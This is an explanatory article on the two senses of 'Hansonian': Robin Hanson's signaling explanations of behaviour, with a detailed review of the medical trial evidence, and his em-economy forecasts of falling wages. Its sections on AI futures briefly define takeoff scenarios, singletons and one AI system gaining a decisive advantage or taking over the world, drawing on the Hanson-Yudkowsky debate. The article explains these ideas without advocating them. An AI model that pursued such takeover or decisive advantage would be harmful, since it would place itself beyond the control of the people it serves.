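# "Hansonian": Robin Hanson's style of explanation and his competitive futures

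## What "Hansonian" means and where the word comes from

"Hansonian" is an adjective made from the name of Robin Hanson, an American economist and blogger. It belongs mostly to the online writing of rationalists (people who try to reason with fewer biases) and effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as they can with the means they have), and it has two quite different meanings. Two invented sentences show them:

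*The Hansonian explanation of the office wellness week is that the managers wanted to look caring.*

*Once a company can copy its best programmer for the price of a server, we get a Hansonian future, like it or not.*

In the wellness sentence, "Hansonian" has its explanatory sense, which means explaining a behaviour by a hidden function, usually signaling, instead of the function people say it has. The programmer sentence uses the futures sense, which refers to a world where a great many agents, human or artificial, compete without restraint and incomes fall towards the bare cost of staying alive.

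The noun after "Hansonian" usually shows which sense is meant. A Hansonian reading or lens is explanatory, while a Hansonian scenario or singularity is a future. The general topic is a less reliable guide. In *Less is More*, a June 2020 profile in The Politic, Anshuman Radhakrishnan asked Hanson whether futurism might really be about something other than the future. Hanson agreed at once and said that people care about the future "as a place to set morality tales". His remark is about futurism, but it is Hansonian in the explanatory sense because it gives a reason why people now talk the way they do. It's therefore safer to ask whether the writer is explaining someone's conduct or describing how a world is arranged. The phrase "a Hansonian take on AI safety" is ambiguous on its own, since the writer may mean that people do safety work partly for prestige or that the danger lies in competition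 among many AI systems.

### Hanson and his readers

Hanson studied and worked in other fields before he became an economist. His university biography, *Robin D. Hanson*, lists master's degrees in physics and philosophy from the University of Chicago, nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA, and a doctorate in social science from the California Institute of Technology. He is now an associate professor of economics at George Mason University, and he was a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute until it closed in 2024.

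The adjective "Hansonian" found its audience through Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors in human reasoning. The blog began in 2006 with Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, as co-bloggers. In February 2009 Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, a community forum, as a spin-off, and Hanson kept the original blog. The two men had debated the future of AI on Overcoming Bias in 2008. The blogger Scott Alexander recalls in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that thousands of readers followed the debate, and that he was one of them, having discovered the community a few months earlier.

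The same people had read Hanson on why we go to school and on what happens when machines can do our jobs, which is probably why they used "Hansonian" for both.

### The explanatory sense in use

Signaling means doing something difficult or expensive because it shows others a quality they cannot observe directly. The difficulty or expense deters people who lack the quality. Suppose an able student would need two months' pay to make the effort of a hard course worthwhile, a less able student would need eight, and employers offer graduates a bonus worth five. Only the able student gains by enrolling, so the certificate is evidence of ability even if the course taught nothing.

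Hanson's own definition, as The Politic gives it, has four conditions. The message goes beyond the literal meaning of the words, the audience cannot check it quickly or easily, it concerns the sender's personal qualities, and those qualities are admired by society or help the sender. A large public gift to charity meets all four. The donor talks about the cause and leaves onlookers to conclude that the donor is kind.

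A hidden motive drives a person's behaviour while they sincerely give another, more flattering one. The wish to impress others is often hidden in this way, but not always. A job applicant, for example, may know full well that they are wearing an expensive suit to impress.

Nobody seems to have recorded who first used the adjective. Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason, was an early user, in a blog post titled *How Contrarian is the Hansonian View of Medicine?* Caplan was commenting on an exchange that followed Hanson's essay *Cut Medicine in Half*, published in Cato Unbound on 10 September 2007, so his post probably dates from that autumn. Hanson had compared modern medicine to a country so afraid of faulty cars that it spends most of its motoring budget on weekly inspections by experts with doctorates.

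Caplan wrote that he had at first taken Hanson for a "brilliant lone nut", but after questioning every health expert he met, he found that Hanson's beliefs about the health benefits of medicine were fairly mainstream. He cited David Cutler, a Harvard health economist, who had replied to Hanson that about 25 percent of care was unnecessary, that needless administration made up another 10 percent of the bill, and that further savings could bring the total near 50 percent. Caplan thought Hanson stood out because he believed this should affect policy.

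Caplan's use is friendly and rather loose. The "Hansonian view" in his title is just Hanson's view of how much medicine does for health. Someone could accept every figure in the exchange and still blame the waste on bad administration. An explanation is Hansonian in the fuller sense only if it also attributes people's continued paying for care that does them no good to something like a wish to show concern for the sick.

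By November 2017 Caplan was using the word more precisely. On the economics site Econlib (2017), he introduced a passage from Hanson as "the Hansonian heart of the matter". In that passage Hanson complains that colleagues press him to say whether people intend their signals consciously, although economists seldom answer that question about any other behaviour they explain. Here "Hansonian" describes a way of reasoning in which a behaviour's function can explain it, whatever the person has in mind. Caplan admires this reasoning but disagrees with it. He holds that whether signaling does harm depends on conscious desire, since people who enjoy sending a signal may lose little by it.

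Alexander uses the word most generously and most broadly. His *Book Review: Age of Em* (28 May 2016) opens with the idea that some people are "destined to become adjectives", as David Hume and J. R. R. Tolkien did. He says Hanson's greatest talent is being "really, really Hansonian". Although the book is about the future, Alexander is praising an ethos that runs through everything Hanson writes, so his usage covers both senses without committing him to either.

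Radhakrishnan's profile has the clearest examples of the explanatory sense. He calls the formula "X is not about Y", as in "Politics is not about Policy", a "Hansonian meme", and he titles his closing section "The Hansonian Lens". His tone is admiring too, though he reports that some readers find the outlook overly cynical and that critics think Hanson overreaches.

### The futures sense in use

The first term to know for the futures sense is "em", which means a whole brain emulation. To make one, technicians would scan a particular human brain closely enough to record its cells and their connections, then run the result as software. If the procedure works, the program thinks as that person would and can do that person's job. Nobody has yet made a human em. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) is about a society of them. *Superintelligence 18*, part of an online reading guide to the philosopher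 Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes Hanson as probably the foremost researcher on the finer details of such an economy. These include how fast different employees would run and whether people would spend time with their own copies.

Incomes are low in Hanson's future because of ems. In a Malthusian condition, named after the English economist Thomas Malthus, population grows at least as fast as output, so income per head stays near subsistence. Many countries escaped this condition over the last two centuries because their economies grew faster than people could raise children. An em needs no childhood, so its owner can make another worker in the time it takes to copy a file and find a machine to run it on. Population growth could then catch up with economic growth very quickly.

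A world is multipolar if no single agent or coordinated group controls the outcome. *Superintelligence 17* summarizes Bostrom's version as a situation in which no single agent takes over the world. He allows that this might happen by itself or because people aimed for it as a safety measure. The opposite is a singleton, a single decision-making agency at the top level that can prevent threats to its control. A singleton could be an AI system or a sufficiently strong world government.

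FOOM, also called "hard takeoff", is one route to a singleton. It is a very fast, local rise in one AI system's ability through self-improvement. "Local" means that one system pulls away from the others, so a speedup of the whole economy, however dramatic, isn't FOOM. The term appears in the title of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), which collects their arguments. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, published the book.

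Most writers who use "Hansonian" of the future are contrasting it with "Yudkowskian". A page on Issa Rice's wiki, *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, puts a "Hansonian slow takeoff" and a "Yudkowskian hard takeoff" in the same table and compares them on four points:

| | Yudkowskian hard takeoff | Hansonian slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Significant changes to the world before AI reaches the critical level of ability | No | Yes |
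| An intelligence explosion | Yes | No? |
| One project suddenly far ahead of everyone else combined | Yes | No |
| One project able to gain a decisive advantage | Yes | No |

The LessWrong post *2012 Robin Hanson comment on "Intelligence Explosion"* also uses the word purely descriptively. It offers Hanson's comment as a possible clue to why people with "Hansonian versus Yudkowskian intuitions" disagree about artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across nearly all kinds of thinking). The poster says that sharing the argument does not mean endorsing it.

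In the comment, Hanson treats the fear of AI as an example of an old fear. He argues that change has been speeding up, so each generation now shares more of its lifetime with descendants who have more power and different values. He thinks it matters little whether those descendants are machines or "biological meat". In this use, the Hansonian intuition is that AI continues the history we already know.

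Neither page mentions subsistence incomes. The full futures sense of the word includes both many competitors and very low incomes, but writers who want a contrast with Yudkowsky often need only the competitors. Some LessWrong commenters use the word even more narrowly, in the phrase "Hansonian model of AI", to mean that intelligence consists of a great many separate modules rather than one simple general method. Readers can safely infer low incomes only where the writer has mentioned ems or some other cheap way of copying workers.

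The blogger Roko used the word in the title of *The Optimistic Hansonian Singularity*, published on 18 April 2023. "Singularity" means a future transformed by machine intelligence, so "Hansonian" here refers to Hanson's ideas about the future. It is harder to tell whether Roko had in mind the society of ems or the contrast between Hanson and Yudkowsky. Hanson's own list of his media coverage, *Press/Media on Robin Hanson*, suggests the contrast with Yudkowsky. The list has a separate heading for *The Age of Em*, but Hanson files Roko's piece under AI risk, next to a podcast from the day before titled "Why Eliezer Yudkowsky is Wrong". The word "optimistic" suggests that some readers expect a Hansonian singularity to be grim, though the title doesn't show whether Roko thought the usual version was better than its reputation or had a more cheerful one to propose.

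### Narrower uses

Demski (2020) created the LessWrong tag *Hansonian Pre-Rationality* for posts on an idea of Hanson's about prior beliefs, which are those a reasoner holds before seeing any evidence. The idea concerns where these beliefs come from and whether the reasoner can still trust them once it knows how it got them. The tag is unrelated to either sense of "Hansonian".

"Hansonian" could also refer to prediction markets, where traders bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. Hanson has worked on them since 1988, and he proposes "futarchy", a form of government that would use them to choose policies. A writer could fairly call such a market Hansonian, and the surrounding discussion of bets and prices would make the meaning clear. This usage seems rare, perhaps because these ideas already have their own names.

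Even people who know Hanson's work disagree about which idea is most his. In the EA Forum discussion of *Controlling for a thinker's big idea*, one reader was surprised that the post had not listed signaling as Hanson's. The author replied that Hanson has many big ideas and that the previous section had already covered signaling. Another commenter doubted that the themes of *The Elephant in the Brain*, Hanson's 2018 book with Kevin Simler on hidden motives, should count as his, since people had discussed them widely before it came out.

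### Hansonian views and Hanson's views

Other people use the adjective, sometimes for views Hanson doesn't hold. In a LessWrong argument about signaling, one commenter used it critically, imagining a "Hansonian fundamentalist" who values the ability to speak Chinese only as a hard-to-fake signal and truth only as a means to status. The commenter added that this fundamentalist was imaginary and not to be confused with Hanson.

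The question mark in Rice's table marks a less obvious case. A note to the table quotes Hanson saying that he "did not dispute" that an AI-based economy would grow faster than today's. He disagreed with Yudkowsky about how fast one AI system could grow relative to the rest of the world. The same note cites Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who considers Hanson a central example of a slow takeoff proponent and says that "no singularity ever" is not Hanson's view. Without the note, a reader could easily take "Hansonian slow takeoff" to mean that AI will never bring explosive growth.

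Calling a future "Hansonian" doesn't mean that Hanson recommends it. He presents the world of ems as a forecast, and he has told readers that if they study these descendants in detail and still feel compelled to disown them, he cannot confidently say they are wrong.

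## Explaining behaviour by hidden motives

In *Politics isn't about Policy*, Hanson uses "X is not about Y" to mean that people usually explain behaviour X by function Y, but some other function, Z, drives X more. Y may still matter. One of his examples, "Clothes aren't about Comfort", can be true of people who own warm coats, as long as style or status influences their choice of clothes more than comfort does.

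Hanson's definition doesn't include a way to measure "more". A reasonable way would be to see how people respond when each function changes. If shoppers give up a lot of comfort for a little style, their clothes are mainly about style. Hanson's estimates go well beyond what the definition requires. In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Robin Hanson on Signaling and Self-Deception* (2018), Tyler Cowen, a fellow economist at George Mason, asked him how much of human behaviour is ultimately some kind of signaling. Hanson answered "well over 90 percent", at least in a rich society.

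### The method

Hanson's case about politics shows how he builds an explanation of this kind:

1. Take the stated purpose. Civics teachers describe politics as a system for choosing policies to deal with common problems.
2. Find behaviour that doesn't fit it. High school students eagerly elect class presidents with little idea what policies a class president could affect. News coverage of adult elections dwells on the candidates' personalities and friends, and few voters care about reforms that could lead to better-informed policies.
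3. Propose a hidden function that fits better. Hanson proposes status. If an athlete wins the class election, athletes gain standing, and adults likewise care about policies mainly for what they show about who deserves respect.
4. Explain why people don't admit it. Hanson thinks many people do know, but believe everyone is better off pretending.

Most of the disagreement is over the third step, because a hidden function has to fit better than every ordinary explanation, not just the one in the civics textbook. A voter with no time to study policy might sensibly use a candidate's character as an easy clue to what the candidate will do in office. Hanson mentions this possibility and rejects it, but he gives little reason beyond finding his own reading more believable.

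### Signaling and self-deception

The hidden function Hanson proposes is usually signaling. The economist Michael Spence showed in 1973 how signaling can make a useless activity worth doing. In his model, able workers produce 2 and others produce 1. School teaches nothing, and a year of it costs an able worker 0.5 and any other worker 1, counting effort as well as money. Employers can't see ability, so they pay 2 to anyone with at least *y* years of school and 1 to everyone else.

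A less able worker who meets a requirement of *y* years ends up with 2 − *y*, which is less than the 1 they would get without school if *y* is greater than 1. An able worker ends up with 2 − *y*/2, which is more than 1 if *y* is less than 2. Any requirement between one and two years therefore separates the two groups. At a year and a half, school would leave an able worker with 1.25 and a less able one with 0.5, so only the able enrol. Employers then find that every graduate does produce 2, so they have no reason to change the rule.

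The arrangement can leave everybody worse off. Suppose half the workers are able. Without schooling, employers would pay everyone the average, 1.5. When a year and a half of schooling is required, able workers net 1.25 and the rest get 1. But an able worker can't gain by skipping school alone, since employers would assume they were less able and pay them 1.

Spence's model involves no deception, since a certificate would be just as convincing if the student admitted to studying only to get it. Simler and Hanson add self-deception in *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018). They argue that people are often unaware of their real reasons because, in a social species, not knowing them is an advantage. Groups punish selfishness, and a person who believes in their own good motives can defend them without lying. In *‘About’ Isn’t About You*, Hanson suggests that much human reasoning may have evolved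 to answer accusations of breaking the group's norms. He thinks this is why, when he describes what everyone does, so many readers reply that they personally are an exception.

An excuse can work even if it fools nobody. Hanson's example is a man drinking from a bottle in a paper bag where public drinking is illegal. A police officer is fairly sure the bottle contains alcohol, but the bag lets the officer claim not to know. A respectable motive can likewise let friends claim not to know about a less respectable one.

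If people sincerely misreport their motives, asking them why they do something reveals very little about their real motives. The evidence has to come from their behaviour, and most of the evidence Hanson has collected is about medicine.

### Medicine: the theory

*Showing that you care* (Hanson 2007) starts from several puzzles about medicine. People give sick friends and relatives more medical help than other kinds of help, and they like to be seen giving it. They take more interest in public signs of a doctor's quality than in private ones. Medical spending rises more slowly than income among individuals but faster than income among nations. Extra medical spending also seems to improve health little compared with other influences.

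His explanation starts with ancestors whose status depended on having allies. They cared about their allies but could not be sure who would stay loyal, so they watched who helped whom in a health crisis. Helping the sick generously became a way to prove loyalty and to stand out from people who only pretended to care, and people today have inherited the habit. If Hanson is right, a family buys treatment partly to show that it cares, and whether the treatment works matters less than whether everyone believes it does.

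The theory does not easily explain help for strangers. In a blog post, also called *Showing That You Care*, Hanson published some of his referees' comments. One referee objected that taxpayers place little weight on the care of a single anonymous patient, and another that national health insurance mostly covers people who are nobody's allies. A reader of the post suggested revising the theory to say that people want onlookers to see them as caring in general. This explains public insurance better, but it drops part of the original theory, in which help reassures the particular person who receives it.

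### Medicine: the trials

There would be much less to explain if extra medicine plainly made people healthier, so Hanson relies heavily on two American trials that gave cheaper care to randomly chosen people.

*The Health Insurance Experiment* (Brook, Keeler and colleagues, 2006) summarizes the first experiment, which the research organisation RAND ran between 1971 and 1982. RAND enrolled more than 7,700 people under 65 for three to five years and randomly assigned them to insurance plans. Some got free care, while others paid 25, 50 or 95 percent of their bills up to a yearly limit. People on the 95 percent plan spent about 30 percent less than people with free care. Their health was generally no worse, except that the poorest and sickest 6 percent did better with free care on 4 of the 30 conditions measured. One of these was high blood pressure, and the researchers projected that free care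 would reduce deaths among those who had it by about 10 percent.

Patients who had to pay cut useful care as well as useless care. In a given year, 28 percent of adults with free care and 19 percent of those sharing costs sought care for acute conditions that medicine treats very effectively. For conditions that medicine rarely helps, the figures were 11 and 7 percent, a fall of about a third in each case. In *Use of Medical Care in the RAND Health Insurance Experiment* (1986), Lohr, Brook and Kamberg suggested that the harm from inappropriate extra care may have roughly cancelled the good from appropriate extra care, which would mean that some of the extra care people received when it was free was well worth having.

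The second trial began in 2008, when Oregon had too few places in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, and held a lottery for them. *Heterogeneity within the Oregon Health Insurance Experiment* reports 89,824 entrants. *The Oregon Health Insurance Experiment* (Finkelstein, Taubman and colleagues) found that winning made people about 25 percentage points more likely to have insurance in the first year. *The Oregon experiment* (Baicker, Taubman and colleagues, 2013) compared 6,387 winners with 5,842 losers about two years after the lottery. Medicaid increased the use of care and the detection of diabetes, and it reduced depression and financial strain. The researchers found no significant improvement in blood pressure, cholesterol or glycated haemoglobin, a measure of blood sugar over recent months.

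Alexander attacked Hanson's use of these trials in April 2024. Insurance improves health only if it leads to more doctor visits, then more diagnoses, then more treatment, and then better health, and a real benefit can become too small to detect at any of these steps. His best example is diabetes in Oregon, where about 17.5 percent of the insured group took diabetes drugs, against 12.5 percent of the others. The drugs lower glycated haemoglobin by about one percentage point in the people who take them, so 5 extra people in every 100 taking them should lower the group average by 0.05 points. The trial's margin of error was about 0.1 points either way, so the effect could easily have gone undetected even if the drugs worked exactly as doctors believe.

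Alexander also objected that the insured in Oregon used only about a third more care than the uninsured. Even if this extra care were proved useless, we would learn nothing about the heart attack treatment that both groups would get anyway.

In *Response to Scott Alexander on Medical Effectiveness*, Hanson replied that he had never called all medicine useless. He claims that marginal medicine, the care people would add or drop if they spent somewhat more or less, typically has a small effect on health and is poor value. He accepted that larger trials would show more. But many of RAND's backers had expected free care to make people much healthier, so the result did surprise them.

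This narrower claim is easier to defend, though the diabetes arithmetic still counts against it. The trials make a large, general improvement over a few years unlikely, but they can't show that the extra care was worthless, particularly for the minority of patients who got a drug they needed.

A much bigger experiment suggests otherwise. In 2017 the US tax authority sent letters to 3.9 million randomly chosen households out of the 4.5 million it had fined for lacking health insurance. Among previously uninsured people aged 45 to 64, there was one fewer death for every 1,648 who were sent a letter. Hanson noticed that of five other age ranges the researchers tried, only one gave a result that was significant at the usual 5 percent level. Jacob Goldin, one of the researchers, answered in Alexander's *Highlights From The Comments On Hanson And Health Care* that younger adults rarely die and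 fewer of them had bought insurance because of the letter, so including them would make an effect harder to detect. He added that people who were and weren't sent letters had died at the same rate beforehand and at different rates afterwards, which is hard to attribute to chance.

### Which care is marginal?

Hanson advises cutting medicine in half. In *Response to Hanson On Health Care*, Alexander asked how someone due to have ten treatments should choose which five to give up. If nobody can tell good treatments from bad, there is no safe way to choose, and if doctors can tell, Hanson seems to be recommending what most of them already believe.

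Hanson said in *Second Response to Alexander on Medicine* that people can tell, at least roughly, which treatments are worthwhile. A patient can look up how a treatment fares in Cochrane reviews, which pool trial evidence, or check whether small hospitals and low-spending regions provide it. They can also ask how strongly their doctor recommends it and consider whether they would pay for it themselves. Alexander said he basically agreed with this, though not with Hanson's reading of the insurance trials.

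Asking whether you would pay for care yourself looks like the weakest of these tests. Patients in the RAND experiment faced that question and gave up effective care about as readily as ineffective care. Goldin also cited a study of Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. A patient's birth month affected how much Medicare would spend on their drugs before they had to pay much more themselves. Deaths rose by 13.9 percent for each $100 taken off this monthly drug budget. The patients at highest risk cut back most on the drugs that would have helped them most.

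Newer evidence also makes it harder to call the health effect small. In *Medicaid's Lifesaving Effects on Low-Income Adults* (NBER, 2025), Angela Wyse and Bruce Meyer studied 37.5 million low-income adults, comparing states that had expanded Medicaid with states that had not. They found that expansion raised enrolment by 12 percentage points and cut deaths by 2.5 percent. If only the people who gained coverage benefited, their risk of dying fell by about 21 percent.

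The estimate is imprecise. Reason's *Debunking the 100,000 Medicaid Deaths Myth* (2025) gives a range of 0.40 to 4.52 percent for the cut in deaths, which by the same division is about 3 to 38 percent for new enrollees. States also chose whether to expand, so this was not a randomized trial. Hanson could still argue about value for money, since the direct cost was about $5.4 million for each life saved. But 21 percent is a large effect, and it weakens the puzzle his theory is meant to solve.

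### Objections to the method

Even if marginal medicine did nothing for health, it would not follow that people buy it to show they care. They might be frightened, badly informed or spending an insurer's money. Alexander adds that a treatment that spares someone a day of terrible pain would not show up in the results of the insurance trials. Hanson defends his account on the grounds that it explains a long list of puzzles with a few assumptions, while a separate explanation for each would need many. That is a fair argument if the puzzles are genuine, but he himself says that his assumptions explain them only "moderately well".

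Other critics complain that signaling can explain anything. When Cowen asked Hanson for voluntary behaviour that has little to do with signaling, Hanson's example was scratching your behind. Cowen also asked about introverts, who seem to avoid display. Hanson replied that introverts are showing people that they have little to hide and are safe to trust. But if going to a party and staying at home are both signals, neither choice can count as evidence against the theory.

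Two signaling theories can also fit the same fact. *Aversive medical treatments signal a need for support*, by de Barra, Cownden and Jansson, offers a different explanation for why useless, unpleasant remedies have lasted so long. Sick people depend on help from others, who have to worry about fakers. A patient who puts up with a nasty treatment shows that the need is real. Here the patient sends the signal, whereas in Hanson's account the helpers do. Both theories fit the survival of bloodletting, so we can't use it to decide between them. It would help to know whether remedies have to be unpleasant, as the paper's theory suggests, or expensive or troublesome for the family, as Hanson's does.

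Anyone explaining behaviour this way also risks confusing a motive with an evolved function. Sugar tastes good because calories helped our ancestors survive, but a child who wants a sweet isn't secretly after calories. Similarly, a father at a hospital bedside may simply love his daughter, even if such love spread because it made people look like reliable allies. Hanson's own theory assumes that our ancestors "honestly cared" about the allies who stayed with them.

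Hanson can partly answer this because he defines "X is not about Y" in terms of functions, so the phrase can be true even if the father has no secret wish. He told Cowen that evolution gave people responses to general cues, such as whether something is difficult or expensive, and that these responses still guide us in places our ancestors never saw, like art museums. This defends the slogan but not the stronger claim that people have hidden motives, for which he needs evidence that people adjust their behaviour to who is watching now.

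### Caplan's charge

On Econlib (2009), Caplan quoted Hanson's pledge to accept his clients' wants as they are and to judge those wants mostly by actions, and argued that this pledge conflicts with Hanson's condemnation of signaling as waste. People who spend heavily to look caring are unlikely to ask for help spending less, and their actions suggest that they want to continue. If Hanson may decide that they secretly want to stop, Caplan wrote, he has "virtually unlimited wiggle room".

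Hanson answered in the comments that he could offer people deals that got them more of what they wanted without making them face their self-deception. He admitted that people might turn down a good deal because accepting it would make them look bad. They might also accept a deal that hurt them for the sake of the signal, but he could avoid suggesting those deals. He gave a better answer to Cowen nine years later. If men show their strength by fighting every day, each may enjoy it until he dies at 25, yet the loss to everyone is enormous. Spence's workers are in a milder version of the same trap, since each able worker wants the certificate and all of them would be better off if nobody could get one.

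Hanson can consistently respect people's wants and still call the result wasteful. Caplan's worry about wiggle room still applies, because Hanson has to know what people want before he can say that a deal gives them more of it. That is easy with Spence's workers, who want pay, but much harder with a family that says it wants its grandmother to get well and may have another motive.

### What would count against a Hansonian explanation

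A Hansonian explanation can fail a test only where the stated purpose and the hidden function would lead people to act differently. For example, if employers relied on a cheap, accurate test of ability and students still paid for just as many years of school, signaling could not be the main reason they enrolled.

The best test for medicine follows from Hanson's claim that people care little about private information on quality. Researchers could give some families confidential figures on surgeons' death rates, and give other families the same figures while letting their friends see them too. If Hanson is right, families should switch surgeons much more often when their friends can see the figures. If they switched just as often when the figures were confidential, that would be good evidence that they mainly wanted the patient to live.

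Another test is whether people would buy as much treatment for their relatives if nobody, including the relative, would ever learn who had paid. If they would, a present wish to look caring could not be their motive, though an inherited habit of caring might still be. To argue against the inherited habit as well, critics would need to show that the extra care does enough good to explain why people buy it, so the size of the effect in studies like Wyse and Meyer's matters a great deal.

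## Futures of many competing minds

Hanson expects most of our distant descendants to be poor, with or without ems. In *This is the Dream Time* (2009), a post on Overcoming Bias, he argues from growth and breeding alone that income per person will eventually fall to near subsistence. Ems could shorten this process from centuries or millennia to a few years.

### Why incomes would fall

Hanson thinks total income can't keep growing faster than population forever. Suppose income doubles only once a century, which is very slow by recent standards. A million years allows 10,000 doublings, which would multiply income by about 10³⁰⁰⁰, but by then our descendants would have only the 10⁷⁰ or so atoms of our galaxy to work with. Even after about 23,300 years, income would be 10⁷⁰ times today's, so each atom would have to supply as much as the whole world economy does now.

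A limit on total income would stop people getting richer, but it would make them poor only if their numbers kept growing. Low birth rates in rich countries might end that growth, but Hanson points to groups that have not followed the trend, such as the Hutterites, an American religious community whose families averaged nine children for a century.

Suppose a group like this makes up 0.1 percent of the population and grows continuously at 2 percent a year, while everyone else's numbers stay constant. There are 999 outsiders for each member at the start, so the group reaches half the population after ln(999)/0.02 years, or about 345. After another 345 years it makes up 99.9 percent, and the world has about a thousand times as many people as at the start. If total income has stopped growing by then, income per person keeps falling until people can afford to raise only enough children to replace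 themselves. Hanson's one exception is that "strong central controls" might prevent this.

### The dream time

Hanson takes his title from the "dreamtime" of Aboriginal Australian belief, which sets a society's values and laws. He thinks our descendants will look back on the present as a time of legend, when people were briefly rich enough to act on wild beliefs and changed history by doing so.

Hanson gives several reasons why people today behave in unadaptive ways. Wealth protects us from the consequences of our mistakes, and knowledge changes so fast that almost nothing looks impossible. We have also inherited habits, such as signaling, that did our ancestors little harm but harm us more today. Modern stories, drugs and advertising affect us far more strongly than anything our ancestors encountered around a campfire. His main example of unadaptive behaviour is that we have far fewer children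 than we could afford.

This example mixes up two kinds of error. Someone who pays for a useless treatment because they think it works has a false belief. But a couple who stop at two children because they want time to travel may have no false beliefs. Their choice is "unadaptive" only because other people will leave more descendants. Hanson needs only the weaker claim that such choices are unadaptive for his forecast, since the fast-growing group would take over even if no one outside it had false beliefs.

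### What copying does to wages

In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), Hanson worked out how far cheap copying would push wages down. His example is an em (he called them "uploads" then) who works as a contract lawyer and has no strong feelings about whether more people like her exist. If somebody offers to pay for a copy of her, she agrees as long as the copy could earn enough for a life worth living. If lawyers' wages are high, the copy could even borrow the price of its own hardware and repay the loan.

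The same reasoning applies to every further copy. Each new lawyer lowers the wage a little, and she stops copying herself only when it reaches the lowest income she would accept for a copy.

Most ems might refuse to do this, but Hanson thinks a few willing ones could fill the profession. The wage would then settle near the lowest that any capable em lawyer would take, and many of the world's contract lawyers would be copies of that lawyer. Over many rounds of copying, ems who valued life even when it was hard would outnumber the rest. They would still spend money on training or rest that paid for itself, but give up luxuries that did not.

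In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of an em's hardware and utilities. He expects this once ems made from about 1,000 people compete for jobs and about 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds are available.

Suppose an em costs $100,000 a year to run and the cost halves every two years. Ten years later it costs $3,125, and Hanson's factor of four puts its wage at no more than about $12,500. A human who does the same job equally well can't charge much more than that. The em can live on this wage because it mainly needs hardware, which has also become cheaper, but the human still has to buy food and pay rent.

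### Human workers and owners

Machines have often raised wages, so Hanson has to explain why ems would be different. His 2008 article *Economics Of The Singularity*, in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, compares tasks to a landscape and machines to a rising sea. When the water covers a task, the people who did it lose out, but the tasks still above water often become more valuable. Mass-produced cars hurt saddle makers but raised the pay of machinists and car designers. So far the gains have outweighed the losses. But if most human tasks lie on a wide plateau, a small further rise could flood nearly all of them at once.

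Ems would probably overtake people at most jobs at about the same time, because they resemble us so closely. An em that is better than people at one job is probably better at most jobs, as Hanson explained in *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), an interview with MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy. Even then, people might keep a few jobs, because some rich people would pay to be served by a human.

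People who own land or shares would do extremely well. If their wealth kept pace with an economy that doubled every month, $1,000 would become about $4.1 million in a year, though someone who started with nothing would still have nothing. Caplan complained on Econlib (2016) that Hanson describes his scenario in lurid language and then wonders why readers are afraid. In plain English, Caplan argued, the scenario is "very bright" for biological humans. He is right about humans as a whole, but most people own little besides their ability to work. Hanson has advised them since 1994 to buy other assets while their wages are still worth something.

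### The em world and its growth

Hanson calls all the copies of one person a clan, and he expects the 1,000 most productive clans to earn most of the wages. Ems mostly work, for perhaps 12 hours of each subjective day. "Spurs" do much of this work. They are copies who start in the morning and end or retire when the workday is over. A typical em thinks about 1,000 times as fast as a human, so signal delays too short for us to notice feel long to it. Ems therefore crowd into a few hot, dense cities, where cooling pipes fill about half the space. Hanson thinks the era might last only a year or two by our calendar, which a typical em would experience as one or two thousand years.

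Hanson expects the em economy to double every few weeks. This is partly because factories today could make their own mass in goods in about that time, and factories in an em economy could make workers as fast as other equipment. Rapid growth wouldn't raise wages, because the number of workers would keep up with it.

His other reason comes from history. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he divided the human past into long periods of steady growth, each far faster than the one before, and asked how fast the next might be.

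| Growth mode | Doubling time, Hanson (2000 revision) | Doubling time, IEEE Spectrum (2008) |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 250,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years | about 900 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 15 years |
| Next mode, if the pattern holds | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | a week to a month |

The two figures for industry differ because 15 years is roughly how long the world economy was taking to double, while 6.3 years is the doubling time in Hanson's model once industry has fully taken over. He gets the forecast of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks by dividing 6.3 years by earlier speedups, which ranged from about 144-fold to 246-fold. The 2008 forecast looks too fast even on its own assumptions, because the speedup Hanson expects, 60 to 250 times, would cut 15 years to between three weeks and three months.

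Three speedups are very little evidence, and one of them is the change from growth in animal brains to growth in human populations. For most of the past, Hanson also had to rely on output figures based on rough population estimates. In the EA Forum discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, a commenter who had written a mathematical paper on the subject said the data were so bad that fancy mathematics might teach us no more than a verbal debate. The wage argument doesn't depend on any of these dates, since wages could fall to the cost of a copy even in an economy that took ten years to double.

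### What might keep incomes up

*Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, by the LessWrong writer Wei Dai, lists six ways to escape Hanson's conclusion. One is that growth never ends, perhaps because value doesn't depend much on atoms, as a better song needs no more of them than a worse one. Hanson once wrote that he knew of no law limiting economic value per atom, though Dai noted that Hanson seemed to have changed his mind. Endless growth is hard to believe in, because it would eventually require each atom to become some 10²⁹³⁰ times as valuable as the whole present economy.

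Moving into space would not help for long. A commenter on *Superintelligence 17* pointed out that the volume we can reach grows at most with the cube of time. Expanding a settled region's radius from 1,000 to 2,000 light years takes at least 1,000 years and gives eight times the volume. In 1,000 years, a population growing at 1 percent a year would become about 21,000 times as large.

The claim about fast-breeding groups is less secure, because children can leave. At 2 percent a year, a group grows by about 75 percent in a 28-year generation. If more than 43 percent of each generation left and adopted outsiders' habits, the group would stop growing. Dai suggested that ideas which draw people away from parenthood might keep winning in this way, since they can spread among adults faster than parents can raise children. Hanson replies, in effect, that selection will eventually favour people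 who resist such ideas.

That may take a very long time, though. One commenter compared the problem to cancer. Any cell that ignored the signals to stop dividing could outgrow its neighbours, yet the body keeps most cells in check for decades. Similarly, a society might add new controls as fast as people found ways around the old ones.

Dai also proposed that countries might limit their populations to stay powerful, because a country that spent too much on raising people would have too little left for machines. Hanson replied that Dai needed to learn more growth theory, without explaining what was wrong with the idea. Dai's remaining suggestion was regular wars or plagues, which would keep the survivors' incomes up only by killing other people.

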